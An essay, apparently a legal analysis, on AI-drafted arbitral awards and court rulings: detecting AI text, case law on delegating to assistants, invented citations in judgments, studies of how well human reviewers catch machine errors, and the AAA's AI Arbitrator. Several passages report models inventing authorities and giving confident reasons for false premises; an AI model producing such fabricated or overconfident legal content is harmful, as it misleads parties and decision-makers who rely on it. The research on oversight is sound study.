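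Some commercial detectors have since become much more accurate. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on reviews, blog posts, news articles, novels and résumés. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even after other software had disguised the AI text. Awards differ from these texts because they are full of standard phrases and quotations. An award may also mix passages written by a person with AI passages that a person has edited, and a score for the whole text is little help in judging whether AI wrote the few paragraphs that decided the case. Developers also have to update detectors for new AI models, so results from 2025 don't guarantee the same accuracy now.

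Even a low rate of false alarms matters if few awards are AI-written. Suppose AI wrote the reasons in 100 of 1,000 awards and a detector flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 900, there are 9 false alarms, and about 91% of the flagged awards are AI-written. If it flags 10% of them, there are 90 false alarms, and only half of the flagged awards are AI-written. A court would need to know the detector's error rate for awards in particular before relying on its results.

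### What courts have said about human assistants

Even a perfect detector would prove only who or what wrote the words, and Russia's challenge in the Yukos case shows that this may not be enough to have an award set aside.

In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The tribunal had introduced a lawyer, Martin Valasek, to the parties as an assistant and contact person. The bills later showed that he had worked 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, while the arbitrators had averaged 1,661 each. Two secretaries, who already handled the administration, had together billed another 5,232 hours. Russia concluded that Valasek must have worked on the substance of the case and asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards partly on that ground.

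Russia also hired two linguists, who compared the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. Both were more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large part of the chapters on jurisdiction, liability and damages. One estimated his share at at least 60% to 70%, and the other at at least 41%.

Puertas and Álvarez explain in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries* that the Hague Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2020 without deciding whether the linguists were right. A linguist may be able to tell who wrote a text but not whether that person wrote on his own authority or under someone else's instructions. The court allowed an assistant to draft even decisive parts of an award, provided the arbitrators check the drafts and take responsibility for them. Russia had not shown that the arbitrators had accepted Valasek's text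 "indiscriminately".

It is difficult to see how Russia could have shown that, because the tribunal and the institution administering the case had refused its request for a rough breakdown of Valasek's tasks on the grounds that deliberations were confidential. The court would not treat this refusal as an admission. It accepted that the tribunal had not fully informed the parties of Valasek's role, but did not consider this serious enough to justify annulment. Puertas and Álvarez broadly approve of the judgment, but do not think secrecy is a compelling reason to withhold a general description of an assistant's work. Russia's later appeals also failed, the last in October 2025.

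The English High Court took a similar view in *P v Q* (2017). The presiding arbitrator had mistakenly sent a law firm in the case an email meant for the tribunal's secretary, asking for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties. One side tried to have the other two arbitrators removed for allowing too much delegation. The judge refused, and also refused to order those two to disclose their communications with the secretary. He held that arbitrators must not give up their personal duty to decide, but that asking for a secretary's views does not prove they have done so. He was especially confident because the presiding arbitrator was an experienced former judge, used to hearing junior assistants' suggestions without being unduly influenced by them.

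In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls that as a trainee in 1999 he wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. Reynolds had told Milo his views of the dispute beforehand, and later revised the draft substantially. The losing company found out about Milo's role from Reynolds's detailed fee note and accused Reynolds of delegating the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work. It said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

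### Does the test fit AI?

All three courts in effect asked whether the arbitrator had exercised personal judgment. That test does not require the assistant to be human. An arbitrator who reaches a decision, tells a model what to write and checks the result against the file should pass, while one who signs an unread draft should fail, whether a trainee or a model wrote it.

The courts' reasons for trusting the arbitrators apply less well to AI. Milo began his draft after Reynolds had explained his views, but an arbitrator can ask a model for a complete award before forming any view. A good trainee who has read the file may warn that a witness contradicted herself, and risks their career if the work is careless. A former judge with experience of disregarding a junior's suggestions may find it harder to disregard a polished draft that gives reasons for every finding.

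AI assistance also leaves fewer traces than human assistance does. Bills revealed the extent of Valasek's and Milo's work, and a misdirected email revealed the secretary's in *P v Q*. A chatbot doesn't bill by the hour, and an arbitrator can use it without sending any emails. A party might notice that an arbitrator charged for suspiciously few hours, but not if the fee follows a scale, and an efficient arbitrator's bill would look similar.

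The Québec claimants could point to invented authorities to show that nobody had checked the text. If an AI draft cites only real cases, a party has to prove, as Russia tried to, that the arbitrator didn't write the text, and it probably won't have bills to use as evidence.

Another American precedent is helpful to parties who suspect AI use, and Morrow cited it for LaPaglia. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), a federal appeals court vacated an award because the panel's chairman had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The court did not require proof that he had changed the outcome, since nobody could measure his influence on the other arbitrators. The influence of an AI draft may be just as hard to measure. But the chairman's lie was easy to prove once discovered, while LaPaglia could not prove that the arbitrator had used AI for any part of the award.

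### Courts, where others reread the decision

Judges make the same mistakes with AI as arbitrators, but more people can notice them. Most judgments are public, and a losing party that appeals has a reason to look up every citation.

In *FJL v TGO*, a South African father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench) ruled against him and in March 2026 ordered that the children stay at the private school while he appealed. Shortly before the hearing on that order, the father's lawyers gave the appeal court a list of 11 discrepancies in the judgment. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian confirmed it. None of the errors came from the written arguments of the mother's counsel, although the acting judge had attributed some of the references to that counsel.

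Many of these errors were less obvious than those in Québec. The acting judge often named a real case but gave a reference that led to a different one. He also attributed quotations to the wrong judgments and, in one passage, joined text from two cases. Only one cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, did not exist.

In *FJL v TGO*, the three appeal judges agreed to uphold the order but disagreed about what to do with the errors. Writing for the majority, Wright (2026) found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman called AI the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not been heard. She applied the correct law to the facts, reached the same result, and considered the errors serious enough to refer the acting judge to the legal profession's regulator.

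This solution was available because an appeal court can decide a case afresh, which a judge hearing an annulment application usually cannot do.

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found errors in them. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order blocking a state law against diversity programmes named people who were not parties and quoted words that were not in the law. In October, the judges told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for an explanation, that an intern had used ChatGPT in the first case and a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity in the second. An arbitrator who issued a confidential award would be unlikely to face such an inquiry from a senator.

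A judge can also sign an order that contains AI errors without having used AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce, signing an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. The order relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

An appeal can fail to catch errors in the precedents a tribunal relied on. In the Indian insolvency case that led the Supreme Court to call for zero tolerance, the first tribunal relied on six precedents in August 2024. The bank's lawyers had not cited them, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). Three had citations that led to no case, and the other three came with paragraphs that do not appear in the judgments. A year later, the appeal tribunal listed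 all six in its own decision without noticing the errors. They came to light only when the losing side's lawyer raised them in a second appeal.

Another round of review helps only if someone looks up the cited cases. The losing party in an arbitration has little reason to pay for that if its lawyers expect a challenge to fail.

### Crude errors and fluent ones

Almost all the court decisions that exposed AI use began with something a reader could check, usually a citation or a quotation. Simson asks of an award without hallucinations, "how would you even be able to tell?" The decisions are therefore better evidence of careless use of unreliable tools than of how often arbitrators and judges use AI.

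Suppose 100 awards contain an AI error that changed the outcome, and 10 of them also cite an invented case. Losing parties might discover the AI use in those 10. If arbitrators then switch to tools that cite only real cases but misread contracts just as often, reports of invented cases would fall to zero. That would look like progress, but there would still be 100 wrong awards.

Crude errors can also wrongly suggest that AI was used. In October 2026 a judge of the US Court of International Trade declined to sanction three lawyers for "outlandish" errors in a brief, after they convinced him that these were editing mistakes and not AI hallucinations, according to Law360's *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors*. The lawyers could defend themselves by explaining how they had worked, but an arbitrator accused of using AI may have to either stay silent or give up some of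 the secrecy of deliberations.

False accusations will probably become more common. Practitioners interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) already see AI leading to more challenges to awards. Parties that have lost millions will find odd phrases in almost any long award, and most will have no better evidence than LaPaglia had.

The owner in the earlier building dispute might have no evidence that the arbitrator used AI. Suppose a model misreads the cap on damages, supports its reading with three real cases, and writes two clear pages that the arbitrator finds convincing. The owner would see an ordinary decision to accept the builder's interpretation and would have no reason to ask about AI.

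## Does a person who reviews an AI draft catch its errors?

Courts will rarely correct a misread damages cap, and the losing party will rarely suspect that a model wrote the passage. That leaves the arbitrator to catch the error when reading the draft before signing it. Most proposals for using AI safely in arbitration, and the AAA's AI Arbitrator, depend on that review.

In experiments, people who review machine output catch some of its errors and miss many. Reviewers caught about a third of the faulty drafts in one medical study and almost nine tenths in another, probably because only the second group could compare each draft with a recording. The experiments below tested doctors, judges, law students and members of the public, so applying the results to arbitrators involves some guesswork. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) concludes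 that no body of evidence shows how often reviewers catch wrong output from legal AI.

### What current models get wrong

The best models now apply the law very reliably when given the facts and the legal sources. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the test case, a passenger has been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge must decide only which state's law applies. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would let her recover the full $750,000. The researchers varied the place of the accident, the doctrine for choosing between the two laws, and which side deserved more sympathy.

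The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Only older models that do not reason step by step did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges' score looks worse than it is. In one version of the case, they had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That standard is flexible, and some judges may have used the discretion it gave them. Many also seem to have found the cap unjust, since 31% applied it, when 46% would have done so if all had followed the law.

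GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence about arbitration, because the model received findings of fact that another judge had already made, along with both sides' briefs and the full text of every source they cited. An arbitrator has to make such findings, including which witness to believe and when the builder's warning letter arrived.

In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal and also followed precedent more closely than human judges had. But in the car accident case, GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did. The newer GPT-5 did not, and it is better at following the law as written.

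Models have been less dependable on questions that lawyers would argue about. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions when asked again, according to Posner and Saran's summary. Those models are old, but in a more recent test, AI judges' answers shifted strikingly with the quality of the advocacy, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. Checking a draft award's citations would not reveal that it favoured a party because its brief was better.

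How often a model invents authorities now depends heavily on the model. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November benchmark of Thai law, tested 33 models and counted the nonexistent laws and sections they cited from memory. The 13 proprietary models almost never invented one, while small models trained for Thai invented from 2% to almost 24% of their citations. Further training on law helped only a little, lowering the rate for GLM 5.3 Flash from 14.9% to 11.1%. An arbitrator should not assume that a product is safe because it is labelled "legal".

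*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that invented citations did not decline steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

In the best-known test of professional research tools, Magesh and colleagues found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions (Stanford HAI, *AI on Trial*, 2024). Legal Dive noted that one tool answered a question about abortion laws with a legal test that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

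LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against relying on those percentages now, because the companies have replaced the versions the researchers tested. It also cites an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The problem persists in some form, but the 33% rate was measured on the older versions.

A model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is guessing. In tests of earlier models, summarised by Williams, Dahl and colleagues found that the models tended to accept a false premise in a question and that their expressed confidence did not track their accuracy. An arbitrator who asks why a notice clause is invalid may therefore get confident reasons even if the clause is valid.

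Tests provide less information about how often models misread a long contract or make claims the evidence doesn't support. *LegalBench*, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, tests whether a model can identify a type of contract clause, but Williams points out that lawyers need failure rates for the documents they produce. He adds that results on clean text do not apply to a scanned 500-page record.

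*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a task closer to an arbitrator's work, the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The models seldom made up facts, but they cited nonexistent statutes and applied real provisions to unrelated points. At first glance, the judgments looked correct even to the exam's jury.

### Two ways a draft can mislead its reader

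Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to accept a mistake in the output or to overlook something missing from it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. In the building dispute, an arbitrator might accept the wrong reading of the damages cap because the paragraph is clear and cites the right clause. If the draft leaves out the builder's fallback defence, nothing on the page reminds the arbitrator to consider it.

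An arbitrator who has read the pleadings and heard the witnesses may remember a defence that an AI draft omits, and can compare the draft with a list of the issues. Williams argues that no review of a text can find an omission, even in principle, because the reviewer would have to redo the work. That is too pessimistic for an arbitrator who already knows the case, but it applies fully to one who knows the case only from an AI summary.

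Anchoring is the tendency to be influenced by the first figure or answer a person sees, and it can affect people who do not trust the AI at all. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), a study cited by Thomson Reuters, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless argument that his claim was worth less than $75,000. They awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the others. A draft that proposes £85,000 could have the same effect on an arbitrator who intends to work out the sum independently.

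Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls an AI draft an especially seductive anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is an opinion column, not an experiment, but the concern is reasonable. An arbitrator who disagrees with 40 pages of reasons has to write new ones, which is more work than crossing out a single number.

There is some direct evidence on arbitrators, though it does not involve AI. In *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, Franck and colleagues (2017) gave international arbitrators problems like those used in earlier research on judges. They found that the arbitrators often decided by intuition but performed at least as well as the judges had. Arbitrators are unlikely to be immune to biases that affect judges.

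The size of automation bias is disputed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Most of the strong results came from online workers with no stake in the task or from experts doing tasks unlike their job. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their usual work. An arbitrator deciding a real case knows the work and has a reputation to protect, so the highest laboratory figures probably overstate the risk.

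### How many errors reviewers catch

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine. The table compares four experiments described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, *For the record*, *Augmentation or erosion?* and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in that order.

| Reviewers | Task | Wrong output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | Edit AI replies to patients' messages | 4 of 18 drafts | They missed two thirds of the faulty drafts |
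| Transcriptionists, then doctors | Correct notes written by speech recognition software | 63.6% of notes had a clinically significant error | 7.8% of notes still had one |
| 27 radiologists | Rate mammograms after seeing a suggested rating | 12 of 40 suggestions | With a wrong suggestion, 20% of ratings were correct among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced; normally about 80% were |
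| Pathology experts | Estimate the share of tumour cells, then see an AI estimate | no figure | They gave up a right answer in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a wrong one in 29 |

The physicians' task is the most similar to an arbitrator's, because they had a complete draft to edit and send under their own name. But a reply to a patient takes minutes and an award can take weeks, so arbitrators have more opportunity to notice a mistake. Since 75% of the physicians considered the tool safe to use, general suspicion or indifference towards it does not explain their failure to catch errors.

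The study of dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues published in 2018 shows that careful review can work. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text while listening to the recording, and the doctor who had dictated the note then checked it. Together they removed the serious errors from almost nine in ten faulty notes. An arbitrator can similarly check a summary against the pleadings, but has no source that contains the right answer when checking a paragraph that interprets an ambiguous clause.

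The radiologists' results are the most worrying because these were specialists doing something close to their daily work. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, and the researchers had made the first ten correct to build trust. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right. The pathology experts did much better, perhaps because they had to make their own estimate first. Their error rate of about 7% understates the bias, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

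Judges have sometimes paid little attention to a machine's advice. In a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a score in only some cases. The score estimated the risk that an arrested person would miss court or commit another crime. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions worse. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, finds at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

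A score is easy to ignore, however, because the judge still has to make a decision. In Catalonia, a prison risk tool called RisCanvi proposes an assessment, which officials then confirm or change. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that they disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that the officials are careless, since the tool may be right about most low-risk prisoners. Yet fewer than one in five of the inmates it labels high-risk go on to reoffend. Reviewing a finished draft award is more like the Catalan procedure than the Wisconsin one.

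Newer trials have given judges and law students language models. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial in which some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, chosen at random, received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on the country's statutes and rulings. Districts with a typical share of judges who had the tool and specific training in it resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality held steady or improved.

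This is encouraging for anyone who fears that AI will lead to many bad judgments, but it is weaker evidence that the judges caught the tool's errors. People appeal when they think a judgment is wrong and an appeal is worth the cost, and a well-written but mistaken judgment may persuade them not to appeal.

AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) describes a trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. Some had a research tool that drew on legal sources, some had OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and some had no AI. AI raised productivity by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with the research tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The students who used o1-preview handed in work with new hallucinations, so their own review had missed them. That model dates from 2024, and its successors hallucinate less.

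Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial, 50 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, and half of the physicians could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians spent 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so those who had access to it must have ignored much of what it got right.

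In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical Economics attributes such results partly to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Many arbitrators are such experts, so some of their corrections may introduce errors into a sound draft.

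### Deciding before seeing the draft

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this on 150 people in Spain, most of them without legal training. The participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave the correct verdict in two cases and the opposite one in the third. Half saw its verdict before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards.

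In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing its verdict answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first then saw the wrong verdict and could change their answers. After that, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Just 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's verdict outright, while another 67 settled for "medium". An arbitrator who distrusts a draft's figure for damages might likewise pick one halfway between it and their own, which would also be wrong.

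Seeing the AI's verdict first helped when the AI was right. In the two cases the AI got right, 63% of the people who saw its verdict first also got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged without help. A good model is right far more often than this one was, so an arbitrator who starts from a good model's draft could decide more cases correctly overall while catching fewer of the draft's errors.

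Other experiments more clearly support deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, people who answered first followed wrong AI advice less often, though they still followed it sometimes.

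Using AI early in a task does not always dull a lawyer's judgment. Midwest Frontier AI describes a randomised trial that University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later in the process, even after they lost access to it. The AI had helped them put together legal materials that they then had to apply themselves, which is different from approving a finished decision.

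For an arbitrator, deciding first would mean writing a short answer to each issue, with the main reason and the evidence for it, before asking for a draft. The Spanish experiment suggests that the arbitrator must keep using these notes after the draft arrives. If the draft's answer differs, the arbitrator should go back to the contract or the testimony to find out why, instead of only comparing a brief note with a longer, persuasive draft.

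### Checking against the source

Opening every cited case is the easiest check, and it would have prevented the annulment in Québec. People still neglect it. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that has recorded hallucinated material in 2,203 court matters, more than half of them in 2026. A written policy is not enough to ensure that people check. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material.

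Reviewers do better if the tool takes them to the right page. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the court ruled for the creditor. Its initial audit of 188 such judgments from Los Angeles found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and another 10% awarded too much. Court staff had approved all of them.

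The researchers then had 66 law students check cases against a list of legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant that cited its source for each recommendation. For requirements that involved searching through many documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. These are the largest reductions, not the averages, and the students had more time than court staff do. The requirements were also fixed in advance, whereas an arbitrator often has to work out which questions matter.

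Longer explanations are a poor substitute for sources. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they reduce overreliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. Arbitrators' review is therefore likely to be weakest on the hardest issues, where they may most want help. A page reference to the damages clause would help them check a draft more than another paragraph defending the model's interpretation.

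Training can also steer people towards work they can check. The Pakistani judges trained in JudgeGPT used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions.

### Counter-arguments and planted errors

Another way to prevent passive agreement is to show the reviewer the best case against the draft. Experiments with this method have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

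Parrish and colleagues (2022) had tried a simpler version in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, giving people one human-written argument for each side. The arguments did not improve accuracy, but showing people relevant extracts from the text did. Arbitrators already get opposing arguments from two sets of lawyers, so they might gain more from rereading the losing side's brief, with its references to the evidence, than from a model's objections.

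Planting errors in drafts addresses a different weakness, which is that people stop looking for things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the same is true of reading drafts, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer.

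Airports respond by inserting fake weapons into some X-ray images so that screeners keep finding things. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies that failed, but a series of short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The sessions made people more willing to report a target without improving their ability to see one, so an arbitrator trained this way might also question more correct passages. Drafts from closed cases would be the safest practice material, since an error planted in a live draft could end up in the award if someone forgot to remove it.

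### Time, pay and responsibility

More time does not guarantee a better review. The pathology experts abandoned right answers at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. An arbitrator short of time might therefore accept as many errors as one with plenty of time, but end up further from the correct sum.

Financial incentives have worked even less well. Enke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, offered some of their 1,236 student participants in Nairobi very large payments for correct answers to a set of problems that included tests of anchoring. These students took 40% longer, but their answers improved very little or not at all. Paying arbitrators more for review might lead them to read for longer without removing the draft's influence. It could still help with checks that mainly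 take patience, such as opening citations and comparing dates.

Studies conflict on whether holding people accountable reduces their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Two years earlier, Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots in a flight simulator that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more often. Arbitrators already sign every award, so having them also sign a declaration that they reviewed the draft may change little.

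Thorough review also removes much of the reason for using an AI draft. Williams cites this as the "verification-value paradox", in which the time that AI saves goes into checking its work. Suppose an arbitrator needs 40 hours to write an award and a model reduces that to 10. If the arbitrator then spends 25 hours checking the draft against the contract, the testimony and the cases, they save 5 hours. A colleague who skims the same draft in 2 hours saves 28, and the award will look just as careful to the parties.

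## What can be checked before an award is issued?

Because the parties cannot see how carefully an arbitrator checked a draft award, they may want someone else to read it before it binds them. The AAA asks the parties to correct its AI's summaries, and the ICC reads every draft award. Other tribunals show the parties a draft, check the citations with software, or have three arbitrators. Most of these checks are good at finding errors that a reader can spot by comparing two texts, such as a wrong date or a missing claim, but they usually miss errors of interpretation such as a misread damages cap.

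### A case before the AAA's AI Arbitrator

Mayer Brown (2025) describes the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator as the first tool that a major institution has deployed to generate awards. The association launched it for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone and, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page, now offers it for commercial disputes that meet the same conditions.

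Suppose the builder in the dispute over the late and defective building files a claim under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The builder uploads the contract and a brief outline of the claim and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's. The owner has 10 business days to agree. If the owner refuses, the AAA refunds the money and moves the case to its ordinary procedure, provided the contract calls for AAA arbitration.

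The builder then files its case, the owner answers and the builder replies, with 10 business days for each filing. They can send statements, exhibits and legal authorities, but nobody testifies. The AI summarises what each side filed, and each side confirms or corrects the summary. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and both sides can comment on it.

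From this point the parties see nothing until the final award. The AI analyses each issue, a human arbitrator it has picked from the AAA's roster comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with references to the record. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AAA stresses that the AI does not decide cases, but under its rules, parties who choose the procedure consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human arbitrator reviews, revises and finalises. The arbitrator can correct the AI's statement of the issues and its analysis before a full draft exists, which is easier than correcting a long finished draft. But the published steps do not require the arbitrator to write down an answer before reading the AI's, although doing so helped in some of the experiments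 on human reviewers.

### The parties check the summary but not the reasoning

The American Arbitration Association called the parties the "first level of human oversight" in its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). They are well suited to part of that job. The builder, for example, knows its own fallback defence and will notice if the summary leaves it out. The table shows how far their review helps with the six kinds of error that AI can bring into an award.

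| Error | Can the parties catch it in the summaries? | What can the human arbitrator check it against? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted defence | Yes, unless the AI drops it later, in the analysis | The builder's submissions |
| Wrong date for the warning letter | Yes, if the date is in the summary | The letter |
| Invented case | Only if the AI puts it in a summary | A legal database |
| Misread damages cap | Only if a summary already misstates the clause | The contract, using their own judgment |
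| Steel price from outside the record | Probably not | The draft's references to the record |
| Wrong sum | No | A fresh calculation |

A misapplied damages cap is hard to catch. The AI can quote the clause correctly in its summary and then apply it to the wrong kind of loss in its analysis. Both parties would have confirmed the summary, but only the arbitrator sees the analysis, and has days to review it. Requiring references to the record helps with facts such as a steel price, because a price without a reference stands out. A reference to the damages clause shows that the clause exists, but the arbitrator still has to work out whether it covers defects.

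Confirming a summary also carries a risk, because a builder that approves an incomplete account of its case will find it harder to complain later that the arbitrator ignored the missing point. Once the award is issued, either side has 10 business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator may not revisit anything else.

### What supports the AAA's figures

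The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and saves 35% to 45% of the cost. It gave almost the same numbers in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, before the tool had taken a case. It attributed them to "early testing" then, but its current page calls them "early results". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The percentages therefore probably come from tests, and the AAA does not appear to have published how many real cases the tool has handled since.

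The claims about speed also conflict. The AAA described to Bloomberg Government a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40% to 50%. That is about twice the reduction it promises on its website. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the agreement to take part and the three rounds of filing last 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting the time for the parties' comments and the award. A case can therefore finish in 45 days only if the parties file early.

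The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). Two construction lawyers, Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler, put the number at about 1,400, from a two-year period. Whichever figure is right, nobody knows how many of those awards were wrong, because almost nobody can appeal an award on the merits. A system that learns to decide as past arbitrators did will learn their mistakes too. The AAA replies that experts refined the system with labelled examples, but it has not shown how much that helped.

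Two practitioners, Bates and Torres-Fowler, reported in Er, Smiley and colleagues' *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025) that fewer than ten human arbitrators were available at the start. The AAA's website now lists 17.

In the same collection, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath raise a harder problem, which is that nobody outside knows how far the human arbitrators defer to the draft. The $2,500 fee leaves little room for a thorough check. At $500 an hour, all of it would pay for only five hours of an arbitrator's time, and the AAA keeps part of it. Five hours may be enough for a dispute over one unpaid invoice, but it is very little for a file with several hundred pages of site reports.

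The law firm Travers Smith suggests parties would want to know how often the human confirms or overturns the AI's decision. That figure would be useful but ambiguous, since arbitrators who change nothing may have excellent drafts or may not be reading them. In Law360 (2025), Bates and Torres-Fowler propose measuring the quality of awards partly by how often parties challenge them in court and win. But that rate would be a poor measure of how often contracts are misread. The AAA could learn more by giving its reviewers drafts with known errors, taken from closed cases, and counting how many of the errors they find.

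### How the ICC scrutinises draft awards

The ICC has had people check draft awards for decades. The ICC Court must approve every ICC award before it can reach the parties. Despite its name, the Court is a committee of the ICC, with 191 members from 119 jurisdictions. Staff lawyers in the Secretariat read each draft and prepare comments, and members of the Court then decide whether to approve it.

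The Court can order changes of form, for instance if the draft names a party wrongly or words an order so that no court could enforce it. On substance, it can only point out a problem, and the arbitrators remain free to decide. If a member of the Court doubts that the damages cap applies to defects, for example, the Court can ask the arbitrators to look at the clause again. They may change their minds, or they may add a paragraph defending the same reading, which improves the award's reasons without changing the result.

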